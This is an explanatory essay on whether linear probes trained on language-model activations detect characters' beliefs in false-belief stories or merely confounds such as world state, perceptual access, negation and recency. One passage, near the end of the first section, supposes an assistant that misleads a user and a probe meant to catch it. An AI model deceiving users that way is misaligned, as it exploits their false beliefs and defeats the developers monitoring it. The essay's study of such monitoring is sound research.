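# Do belief probes read beliefs? Perceptual access, world state and other confounds in language models

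## False-belief stories, activations and probes

A belief probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict whether a character in a story believes a given statement. Its only input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the story. Such probes often do well, but it is harder to tell what they have learned, because a story about a mistaken character also differs in plainer ways from a story about a well-informed one, and a probe can score well by using any of those differences.

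The stories come from psychology, where the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to other people is called theory of mind.

### The false-belief task

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves the family chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is at the playground. They then asked where Maxi would look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard. Among children of four to six 57% did, and among those of six to nine 86%, according to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. In the best-known later version, a girl named Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box.

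Research on probes has its own stock example, which Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) took from BigToM, a collection of short stories for testing language models. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. While she is busy, a coworker who didn't hear the order replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The story ends with Noor either seeing the swap or not seeing it, and the question is what she believes is in the pitcher.

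The pitcher holds almond milk in both versions, and the reader knows it. If Noor missed the swap, she still believes the pitcher holds oat milk and will serve the drink accordingly. The correct answer has to match her belief because only her belief explains what she does next. The version in which she sees the swap cannot test whether a respondent tracks her belief, since a respondent who ignored Noor and reported what the pitcher holds would also answer "almond".

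A respondent can also pass the false-belief version without tracking beliefs, though people notice this less often. "Oat" is the correct answer to the question about Noor, but it is also what the pitcher held at the start. A respondent who always reported the original state would therefore pass every false-belief story of this form. Ruling out both habits requires both versions, which differ only in whether one sentence contains "sees" or "does not see".

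### Correct answers and shortcuts

This loophole was central to a dispute that began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models on forty stories of this type. He concluded that theory of mind had emerged in the newer models as a by-product of training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of the stories as six-year-old children do.

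*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed one or two details in Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly completed the sentence about her belief with "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. In other versions, it gave "chocolate" 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend whom she believed had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out, then both men leave and return. When asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%.

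With the transparent bag, a differently worded prompt ("She loves eating") made the model favour popcorn again, at 58%. Ullman's argument does not depend on the model failing every time. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261 does not deserve a mark of 99% in multiplication, because the one failure suggests that it had memorised answers and never had the procedure.

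Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, expanded Ullman's handful of cases into a test set of 183 questions. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects, but 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the object lay on top of the containers instead of inside them. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two variants, respectively, so the newer model did better on the standard story but much worse on the variants. Shapira and colleagues also noted that Kosinski's first set contained only false-belief stories, so a model could pass it without tracking what the characters believed. Kosinski's published study did add control trials, as Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their letter, *Do large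 language models have a theory of mind?* They ask for more such controls, as in animal research, where researchers have to rule out simpler explanations, such as associative learning, before claiming theory of mind.

A shortcut can even raise a model's score above the human score. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people and found that LLaMA2 outperformed the people only on the faux pas test, in which the respondent has to recognise that a speaker said something hurtful without knowing it. Follow-up versions that varied how likely the speaker was to know the relevant fact showed that this lead was illusory. The model may simply have been biased towards attributing ignorance, which is the right answer in a standard faux pas story.

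Models have improved a great deal since then. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put nearly all its probability on the container where the character would expect the object, while the older GPT-4o, in one condition, gave the object's true location in 70% of its responses. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. All three had perfect scores on stories of the Sally–Anne type. They also passed most of a set of new variants, written on Ullman's principles, that could not have been in their training data. They still did poorly on two variants. With transparent containers, GPT-5 earned half marks and the others scored zero. When the object was on top of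 things, in plain view, every model scored zero.

In one of these failures, a flower has moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, where the returning character can see it just by looking. Claude's summary of its reasoning called the story a classic false-belief task and concluded that the character would go to the chest. Claude seems to have applied the false-belief template to a story it does not fit. De Haan and colleagues instead attribute the error to the difficulty of picturing the scene. Later work described in *Understanding Large Language Models* gives their explanation some support, because spelling out the physical consequences of a change (for instance, that one can see through glass) removed many of the errors on Ullman's variants, but the answers alone are consistent with either explanation.

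Harder stories also lower the scores of newer models. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on stories with many interleaved changes, without asking them to reason step by step. On questions about what one character believes, GPT-6 Sol scored 92% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.5%. On questions four levels deep (where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?), their scores fell to 32.5% and 16%. People averaged only 33.3% across all levels when they could not reread the story, so a low score on these questions is weak evidence that a respondent lacks theory of mind.

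The more useful finding for the study of probes comes from an audit of an older benchmark, Hi-ToM, by You and colleagues. In half of its one-level questions, the correct answer is the object's real location. In 85% of its four-level questions, the correct answer matches either the real location or the answer to a shallower question. A high score on Hi-ToM is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its answers.

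Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for doubt in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions of what people would do agreed poorly with its own inferences about their mental states. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) write that behavioural success alone "cannot reveal how the task is being solved", and they examine the model's internals instead.

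### Activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the current vectors to compute an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to predict the next token.

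Part of each update comes from attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head at the last word of Noor's story can bring forward some of the information stored in the vector at "almond" or at "not". Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the main model in the study by Sahin and colleagues, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, 1,920 heads in all.

The term "activations" covers all of these numbers, whether they come from the residual stream or from the output of a single head. Researchers looking for beliefs usually record them at the last token, after the model has processed the whole story. This is a sensible choice, but the activations at that point may carry information about almost anything in the text, including the swap, the coworker, the negation and the last kind of milk mentioned.

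### Linear probes

To train a probe, a researcher collects many stories, pairs each with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", runs the language model on them and saves the activations. Each example also gets a label *y*, which is 1 if the statement is true from the chosen point of view and 0 if it is false. (Zhu and colleagues used two points of view, Noor's and that of an all-knowing reader.) The probe is then a logistic regression:

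p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *x* is the vector of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number, the bias. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts w·x + b into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a story's activations lie.

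Training means choosing *w* and *b* so as to make the cross-entropy loss small over the N training examples:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

If the right label is 1, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident errors add the most. Training updates only the probe and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

With thousands of activations and perhaps a few hundred stories, a probe can fit its training examples by chance. Researchers therefore report accuracy on held-out stories, which were not used in training. If half the labels are 1, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. For Noor's point of view, probes on most heads were about as accurate as guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80%.

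Researchers prefer linear probes to more powerful ones because a linear probe can compute very little. If a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover the label, the language model must have done most of the computation. This inference still needs checking, which researchers do with control tasks that use arbitrary labels.

### What predicts the label

Held-out accuracy shows that activations correlate with the label in new stories, but not which property of the stories connects them. If the held-out stories come from the same template as the training stories, as they do in BigToM, they share all of the template's regularities, including unintended ones. For example, Noor believes that the pitcher contains almond milk only in the version of the story where she sees the swap, so a probe that detected only the word "not" would be right about this belief every time.

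The label a researcher chooses for a probe can differ from the variable a network encodes, even when the task doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy on the same model rose to 99%. The first probes correctly measured how well colour could be decoded linearly, but they didn't identify the variable that the model encoded linearly, which was whose disc it was.

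For belief, four rival variables need watching.

- World state is how things are in the story at the moment of the question: the pitcher holds almond milk, whatever Noor may believe.
- Perceptual access is whether the character witnessed the event. Noor may miss the swap and still come to believe in the almond milk, if the coworker tells her about it afterwards.
- Words of absence are phrases such as "does not see" or "while she was away", which signal a false belief in most stories of this kind and which a rewrite ("Noor had her back to the counter") can remove without changing what she believes.
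- Order or recency of mention is a matter of position in the text. Oat milk comes up first and almond milk last, so "the first milk named" picks out Noor's false belief and "the last milk named" picks out the truth.

Unlike some of these variables, perceptual access is one of the causes of belief. A system that worked out what Noor believes would have to represent her perceptual access somewhere, so finding it in the activations doesn't count against the system tracking her beliefs. But a researcher who finds it and calls it belief is making a mistake.

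An assistant that misleads a user relies on the user's false belief, so a developer might hope to catch this by reading from the activations what the assistant represents the user as believing. A probe that had learned world state instead would work when the user's beliefs were true but fail when they were false, which are the cases the developer built it to catch. A probe that had learned to detect words describing absence would miss the false belief of a user who was present throughout but had been lied to.

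## The standard experiment and what its labels can show

Zhu and colleagues' study, which used stories like Noor's, set a pattern for later belief probes, and its design is simple enough to analyse by hand. The researchers paired each version of a BigToM story with each of two statements, which they added to the end. For Noor, these are "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", so the two versions of her story yield four texts. The model gets no question or instructions. The researchers record the output of each attention head at the last token, which is the end of the statement.

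Each text has two labels. The protagonist label is 1 if the statement is true according to Noor, and the oracle label is 1 if the statement is actually true at the end of the story.

| Noor | Statement | True in the world? | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sees the swap | almond | yes | 1 | 1 |
| sees the swap | oat | no | 0 | 0 |
| does not see it | almond | yes | 0 | 1 |
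| does not see it | oat | no | 1 | 0 |

Each label is 1 in two of the four rows, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The labels agree when Noor sees the swap and disagree when she doesn't, so a probe that predicts the oracle label perfectly would score only 50% on the protagonist label. If the experiment had used only true-belief stories, the two labels would have been identical, and a probe for one would have been indistinguishable from a probe for the other.

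### What the probes scored

In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the oracle label was easy to decode from many heads, in every part of the network except the first layers. The best head averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random training and validation splits. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents its own belief about the story.

The protagonist label was much harder to decode. The figure of over 80% for a group of middle-layer heads comes from the main text. In the appendix, the best head's accuracy averaged over the 100 splits is 78.3% (95% confidence interval 77.4% to 79.2%). The average is a better guide because the highest of 1,024 accuracies on any one split will be partly due to luck. The ten best heads for the protagonist label are all in layer 10, while those for the oracle label are in layers 13 to 15.

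A second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, gave similar results, with the same tilt towards the oracle label. So did probes on ToMi, an older collection with a much plainer style ("Evelyn exited the cellar. Owen moved the belt to the envelope").

Mistral's own answers were less accurate than its probes. On two-option questions about the main character's belief, it was right 95% of the time when she had seen the change and 33% of the time when she hadn't, so it mostly reported how things really were. Yet a probe on one head recovered the protagonist label in about three quarters of the false-belief texts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such heads "implicitly encode the belief status of other agents". Whether the result supports this depends on what else could have produced the same accuracy, much of which can be worked out from the table above.

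### The protagonist label as a combination of two simpler facts

Let *s* be 1 if Noor saw the swap and 0 if she didn't, and let *t* be 1 if the statement is true in the world and 0 if it is false. The oracle label is *t*. The protagonist label is 1 exactly when *s* and *t* are equal. If Noor saw the swap, her belief matches the world, so she would accept the true statement. If she missed it, she still believes the old milk is there, so she would accept the statement that is false in the world. Logicians call this function XNOR. Its opposite, XOR or "exclusive or", is 1 when the two inputs differ.

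The consequences worked out below are deductions from this labelling scheme. Zhu and colleagues do not report them.

A probe that reads only one of the two facts scores 50% on the protagonist label. Suppose it reads only *t* and labels a statement true for Noor whenever it is true in the world. It is right in both rows where she sees the swap and wrong in both rows where she doesn't. Reversing the rule makes the right rows wrong and the wrong rows right, so the score is still 50%. A probe that reads only *s* also scores 50%, because each version of the story contains one statement that Noor accepts and one that she rejects.

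Reading both facts helps, but a linear probe can't use them fully. Its score on these two features has the form

z(s, t) = αs + βt + b

and it predicts 1 when z is positive. To get every row right it would need z(1, 1) and z(0, 0) to be positive and z(1, 0) and z(0, 1) to be negative. But

z(1, 1) + z(0, 0) = α + β + 2b = z(1, 0) + z(0, 1)

so the same number would have to be both positive and negative. Three rows out of four are possible. The score s + t − 1.5, for instance, is positive only if Noor saw the swap and the statement is true, and it goes wrong only on the last row of the table. The ceiling is therefore 75%. XNOR and XOR are unusual in this respect: as *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) notes, they are the only two of the sixteen Boolean functions of two variables that a single linear threshold cannot compute.

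Zhu and colleagues tested their ten best heads against a baseline of 75%, without explaining the choice, and all ten scored significantly above it after a strict correction for multiple testing. The baseline is right for this purpose, but the best head beat it by only about three points.

Their separate figures for the two versions of the stories are more convincing. Within each version *s* never varies, so a probe that adds up *s* and *t* can beat guessing only if *t* raises its score in the texts where Noor sees the swap and lowers it in the texts where she misses it. One weight cannot do both, even with random noise in the activations, so such a probe should score 50% or less on at least one version. The best head scored 80.7% on true-belief texts and 76.2% on false-belief texts, and none of the ten best fell below 70.5% on either. These heads must carry some information besides separate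 readings of *s* and *t*.

In Noor's story, perceptual access and the words "does not see" vary together, so *s* stands for both. World state and recency of mention also vary together, so *t* stands for both. By the same arithmetic, none of these variables can explain the results for layer 10, either alone or in a weighted sum.

But a combination of them can. A probe that had access to the interaction between "the text contains 'not'" and "the statement names the last milk mentioned" would score 100% without any information about Noor.

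### The four-way probe

Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict both labels together. There are four possible answers: the statement is true for both Noor and the oracle, false for both, true only for the oracle, or true only for Noor. The probe is a multinomial logistic regression, which gives each answer *k* its own list of weights and its own bias, computes four scores, and turns them into probabilities:

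p_k = exp(w_k·x + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·x + b_j)

Guessing now gives 25% accuracy. The best head, in layer 12, averaged 79.0%, with 84.0% on true-belief texts and 75.3% on false-belief texts. This is weaker evidence of belief than predicting the protagonist label alone, although it looks more impressive because the probe has to keep two points of view apart.

The reason is that each of the four answers corresponds to exactly one row of the table, and *s* and *t* already identify the row. The probe never has to compute XNOR. To see how little it needs, write the two facts as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and call them *S* and *T*. The following scores are enough:

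| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| true for Noor and for the oracle | S + T |
| false for Noor and for the oracle | S − T |
| true for the oracle only | −S + T |
| true for Noor only | −S − T |

For every text, the correct answer scores 2, two others score 0 and the remaining one scores −2. If Noor sees the swap and the statement says "oat", *S* is +1 and *T* is −1, so "false for both" scores 2. A four-way probe can therefore be right every time even if the model represents whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true, but not what she believes.

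In the case just described, the direction for "true for Noor only", in the last line of the table, is simply the sum of "did not see" and "not true in the world". Yet it looks like the best candidate for a pure false-belief direction, and Zhu and colleagues later steered the model with it.

A model that did represent Noor's belief would also pass. Any two of the three facts (what Noor saw, what is true, what she believes) determine the third, so a probe could identify the row from any pair of them. We cannot tell from the four-way accuracy which pair it used.

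The published numbers are weak evidence that layer 12 carries access and truth separately and that the four-way probe relates them. Whenever the four-way probe picks the correct row, it also gets the protagonist label right, so the layer 12 head with 79.0% four-way accuracy predicts that label correctly at least 79.0% of the time. Yet no layer 12 head is among the ten best for the ordinary two-way probe, so the two-way probe's accuracy on that layer is at most 76.5%. The gap is small, and the two sets of probes may differ in other ways.

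Zhu and colleagues also tried a more powerful probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, and accuracy rose overall. They infer that some of the heads hold more complex representations of belief. However, such a network can compute XNOR by itself, so accuracy would also rise if the heads held only the two inputs to XNOR.

The results on other material share this weakness. Across Mistral's heads, four-way accuracy on BigToM correlated at 0.86 with four-way accuracy on ToMi, and Zhu and colleagues read this as a sign that the representations are general. But a ToMi story in which someone leaves the room before the belt moves has the same four rows as Noor's story, with "was in the room" in place of "saw". In a further BigToM task, the story describes what the character does next and leaves the reader to infer what she saw. Replacing "saw" with "acted as if she knew of the change"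 gives the same table for that task. The correlation suggests that the same heads carry the information that determines the labels in quite different texts, but it adds no evidence that they represent belief.

### Accuracy above 75%

That leaves the two-way probes in layer 10, which do need an interaction between *s* and *t*. Noor's belief is one such interaction, but neural networks seem to produce interactions between features freely, including ones with no evident use.

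It takes only one extra ingredient to make XNOR available to a linear probe:

XNOR(s, t) = 1 − s − t + 2·(s AND t)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum, so the probe can compute it if the activations contain *s*, *t* and anything that tracks "both are true". A single artificial neuron that adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0 gives exactly this AND, but the network doesn't need a dedicated neuron. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small one-layer network to make every pairwise AND of 100 inputs readable and found that it spread each AND over all its neurons. In a simplified version of that network, each neuron gives each input a weight of either 0.1 or −0.25. No neuron computes the AND of two particular inputs, but adding up the neurons that give both inputs a positive weight and those that give both a negative weight, subtracting those with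 mixed weights, and multiplying by four gives the AND.

A probe may succeed even on a random network. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a single layer can compute the ANDs of many pairs of features with fewer neurons than pairs. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the paper also shows that suitable random one-layer networks already make all the pairwise ANDs readable, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. The survey concludes that a successful probe for an AND can detect functions "available in random activations", and that showing a trained model relies on them requires evidence from later computation.

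In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks (2024) looked for such combinations in a real language model, LLaMA-2-13B. Marks wanted to refute a suggestion by Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that a model which linearly represents two features will often represent their XOR as well. Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing the word "not", and put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. There is no obvious reason for a model to represent whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present, but linear probes read this XOR with almost perfect accuracy. The same was true of the other XORs Marks tried, such as whether exactly one of the words "true" and "banana" appeared after a random passage, and Marks conceded the point to Shah.

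Replies to the post reported mixed results. One reader repeated the experiment on product reviews with a different model. Probes read each of the two features with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, which a probe can reach by computing "or". Another reader reported that XOR probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, beat 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. Random wiring alone does not seem to explain Marks's result. After Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, probes for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" no longer beat the 75% baseline, although both features remained readable. A third reader found that random networks made XORs readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Another proposed explanation was that a model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, for instance because both compete for the same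 attention heads, and that a probe can detect this interference.

So the XOR of two features is often readable, but not always. The 78% accuracy on the protagonist label is therefore some evidence that the model relates what Noor saw to what the statement says. It would mean almost nothing if every pair of features came with a readable XOR. We still don't know what the model uses this relation for.

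In comments under the post, Shah gives an argument for each side. The argument against treating all such combinations as accidents is that "true according to Alice" is useful for a language model to track, unlike "exactly one of 'true' and 'banana' is present". The protagonist label is "true according to Noor", and computing it would help a model predict what Noor will say or do next. This gives the belief interpretation some initial support that arbitrary XORs lack.

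But Shah also suggests that combining other features with the presence of "not" may be how a model handles negation, and Marks agreed that a model might have learned to do this in general. In BigToM the false-belief version typically differs from the true-belief version by a "not", so doing this could produce the protagonist label as a by-product. The model would then be using the interaction for something useful without tracking Noor's belief.

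Marks's probes reached almost 100% accuracy on arbitrary XORs, while the best belief probe reached 78.3%. This gap doesn't show that belief is less well represented than arbitrary XORs, because Marks's probes read the whole residual stream (5,120 numbers) and Zhu's read the output of one attention head. The features also differ in difficulty, since "is true in the story" requires some comprehension and "begins with 'Alice'" requires none.

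Newgas offers a reason to worry less about interactions when training probes. In the simplified network described above, a probe needs considerably larger weights to read an XOR than to read one of the original features (by Newgas's figures, the norm of the weight vector is about 2.4 times as large). Most training methods penalise large weights, so they tend to favour the plain feature whenever it predicts the label equally well. In a training set of true-belief stories alone, this would favour *t*, and the resulting probe would get every false-belief text wrong. With all four rows in the training set, the plain features cannot fully predict the label, so the probe has to use the interaction despite the larger weights.

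A fairer test of Zhu's heads would use the same heads and texts. One could give every statement an arbitrary property, such as whether it has an even number of words, and train a probe on the XNOR of that property with *s*. If the layer 10 probe scored about 78% on this as well, the protagonist result would reflect how readily these heads encode interactions in general. If it scored 50%, and a probe could read the arbitrary property itself, the belief interpretation would be much better supported. Zhu and colleagues report no such comparison, and their random steering directions address a different problem.

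### The same labels with video

Researchers have since applied the protagonist and oracle labels to models that process video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a data set in which two agents, drawn as coloured triangles, move between three rooms on a small grid. The white agent enters the red room while the yellow agent watches. The yellow agent then goes into the green room and either leaves the door open or closes it, and the white agent moves to the purple room. The data set has 1,296 episodes, each with a video and a written description, half with the door open and half with it closed.

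This pairing works well as a test of answers. Given both video and text, GPT-4o was right in 100% of the closed-door episodes and 6.2% of the open-door ones, so it almost always named the original room. Its perfect score on false beliefs is therefore very weak evidence that it understands them. Mistral had the opposite bias on BigToM, and in both cases the second version of the story revealed the bias.

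The statements in GridToM follow the same table as Noor's. "The white agent is now in the purple room" is true in the world, and it is true for the yellow agent only if the door was open. The 75% ceiling does not carry over, however, because Li and colleagues built the training pairs for their probes differently. For open-door episodes, they contrasted a correct statement with an incorrect one, as Zhu and colleagues had. For closed-door episodes, the positive example was the video as the yellow agent would see it, with everything beyond the door masked, and the negative example was the full video from above.

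This adds a third feature, and it removes the need for any interaction. Let *d* be 1 if the door was open, *t* be 1 if the statement is true in the world, and *m* be 1 if the video is masked. The score

t + d + 3m − 1.5

is positive for every positive example and negative for every negative one, whichever statement accompanies the closed-door videos. (This too is a deduction from the design.) A linear probe could therefore reach 100% by adding up whether part of the screen is blank, whether a door is open and whether a statement is true. It would not have to work out what the yellow agent believes, or even connect the blank area with the yellow agent.

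Li and colleagues found that many heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, from the middle layers to the last, predicted the protagonist label accurately, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found only a few. Li and colleagues attributed the difference to the simple grid world, which contains little information to process. The masked videos seem at least as likely an explanation, since a large blank area is easy to detect and helps with half of the training pairs. The data set for the probes also had only 148 examples, a quarter of which were used for validation.

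Li and colleagues' probes for second-order beliefs (where does the white agent think the yellow agent thinks it is?) avoid the problem. They contrast only correct and incorrect statements. But the correct answer again depends on how the door's state combines with the room named in the statement, so the 75% ceiling still applies, and it is still unclear what an accuracy above 75% would mean.

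## Probes that read what is true in the story

World-state leakage happens when information about what is true in a story is mistaken for, or obscures, information about what a character believes. The term covers three problems. First, a data set's labels may match the facts so closely that a probe can score well by reading only the facts. Second, the facts may be much easier to read from a model's activations than any character's belief. Third, a model may answer a question about a character's belief by stating the facts, regardless of what its activations contain. Better-balanced stories solve only the first problem.

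### Labels that follow the facts

Let *q* be the share of items in which the character's belief is true. A probe that reads only the facts of the story gets these items right and the others wrong, so its accuracy is *q*. If half the beliefs are true, it scores 50%. In ordinary conversation, people are mostly right about the things around them, so *q* might be 95%, and a probe that ignored beliefs would then score 95%.

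More generally, a probe with accuracy a_T on true-belief items and a_F on false-belief items has an overall accuracy of

A = q·a_T + (1 − q)·a_F

With *q* at 0.8, an overall accuracy of 85% could mean 85% on both kinds of item, or 100% on true beliefs and 25% on false ones, which is worse than guessing. Setting *q* to 0.5 removes the fact-reader's advantage, but an overall 75% could still mean 75% on each kind, or 100% on one and 50% on the other. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy on false-belief items separately, as Zhu and colleagues did, even when the data set is balanced.

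The newer data set in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reduces this problem through its choice of questions. A program generates each story and records where every object is and where each person believes it to be. It then picks four questions per story, giving priority to those whose answer would change if they asked about someone else. For such a question, at least one person must be wrong about where the object is, so its true location cannot be the correct answer for everyone. It can still be the correct answer for the person named in the question, so the separate figure remains necessary.

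### Facts and beliefs by layer

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended Zhu and colleagues' experiment to six Llama-2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion. They kept the BigToM stories and the two labels, but each probe read the whole residual stream at the last token instead of the output of one attention head.

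Accuracy on the oracle label (whether the statement is true in the story) rose to nearly 100% within the first layers, and sooner in larger models. Even Pythia-70M, which has six layers, reached 95%. Accuracy on the protagonist label (whether the statement is true according to Noor) started low and rose only in the middle layers, reaching about 80% in Llama-2-13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B. Training on instructions and human feedback improved accuracy on the protagonist label by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B, but made little difference at 70 billion parameters.

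The figure for Pythia-12B is below the 75% that a probe can reach by adding separate readings of what Noor saw and what is true, so it is not evidence that the model represents her belief. The figure for Llama-2-13B is slightly above 75%.

Oracle accuracy was also more robust to changes in the text than protagonist accuracy. When Bortoletto and colleagues added a second belief statement from an unrelated story, oracle accuracy stayed around 95%, while protagonist accuracy fell in every Llama-2 model. Adding ten random tokens before the statement also generally lowered protagonist accuracy.

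We should expect some of this gap. A model has to work out what happened to the milk before it can work out what Noor believes about it, so her belief should become readable in later layers than the facts. But if the model stored a record of her belief alongside its record of the facts, a statement should be about as easy to check against one as against the other. The gap should then close, but in most of these models it did not.

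When the training set is balanced, a supervised probe gains nothing by reading what is true in the story, because that matches the protagonist label only 50% of the time. This confound matters more when the training set is unbalanced, or when a researcher looks for a belief direction without labels and picks whichever direction stands out most.

### The smallest model

An oracle accuracy of 95% in Pythia-70M could mean that a very small model follows the swap and updates its record of the pitcher's contents, but it could also have a much simpler explanation. The inference that follows is based on the experiment's design, and Bortoletto and colleagues do not draw it.

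Noor's story mentions oat milk three times and almond milk once, and almond milk comes last. A probe could get the oracle label right for this story by detecting whether the statement names the milk mentioned only once, or the milk mentioned last. Neither cue requires understanding what a swap is.

The protagonist probes did worse than guessing in the early layers, which points towards a further possibility. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting, and when they cut training to fewer than ten iterations in one model, accuracy returned to chance. (They found the same pattern when they reproduced Zhu and colleagues' results, where the code had raised every accuracy below 50% to 50%.) But a probe that has fitted random noise should score about 50% on held-out texts. It can score reliably lower only if the held-out texts resemble its training texts and have the opposite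 label.

BigToM contains many such pairs. "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk", followed by the almond statement, differs by only a couple of words from the version in which she does not see it. The two texts have opposite protagonist labels but the same oracle label. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the validation set, a probe that had only memorised "this story with the almond statement" would get the protagonist label wrong and the oracle label right. Such memorisation would explain both the protagonist scores below chance and the nearly perfect oracle scores in layers where the model has done very little processing.

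Keeping all versions of a story on the same side of the train/test split would test this. If Pythia-70M still scored 95% with that split, and also on stories in which the final contents were neither the last nor the least often mentioned, that would be good evidence of a world model. Until then, a surface cue or memorisation of another version of the story seems the likelier explanation. Memorisation is less of a concern for the protagonist scores in the middle layers, because it would tend to lower them.

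### Answers that default to the facts

Mistral's answers in Zhu and colleagues' study mostly matched the real situation, even when the character had missed the change. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar tendency and tracked it through training. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The model then continues either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".

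With the second ending, the larger Olmo2 models (7 and 13 billion parameters) favoured the fridge at the end of their main stage of pretraining, so they did worse than chance on false beliefs. Later training improved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers. With "thinks", both models did better than chance on false beliefs, but the verb also made them favour the garage more in stories where David had watched Marta move the wine. A model that associates "thinks" with being wrong would produce both results.

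The 13-billion-parameter model learned to report the wine's location earlier in training, and more accurately, than it learned to report where David would look. A further test suggests that facts don't always override beliefs in this model. Rivière and colleagues asked where Marta would look for the wine. Marta moved it, so the answer is always the fridge. But when David had a false belief, the model leaned towards the garage, as if Marta shared his mistake. Leakage can evidently occur from one character to another, as well as between a character and the facts.

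The oracle label concerns a pitcher that exists only in the story, but models also learn facts from their training data, such as where the 2026 World Cup final takes place. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that proposes and runs experiments on the inner workings of models. The paper also studies what happens when a fact the model has learned conflicts with a belief that the prompt attributes to someone. The prompts state that James believes the final is in Los Angeles, then ask either where it really is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is.

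| Model | Fact, no belief mentioned | Fact, after James's belief | James's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 92.5% | 78.6% | 83.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 96.0% | 99.4% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95.2% | 100% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99.6% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 69.3% |

The interference goes both ways. Pythia-1B sometimes gives Los Angeles as the real venue, and all six models sometimes give the real venue as James's belief. The three commercial models almost never get the real venue wrong, but they often give it as James's belief. Their scores are not comparable with those of the small models because they answered multiple-choice questions designed as stress tests, on facts they had already shown they knew. The researchers scored the small models by which of two completions was more probable.

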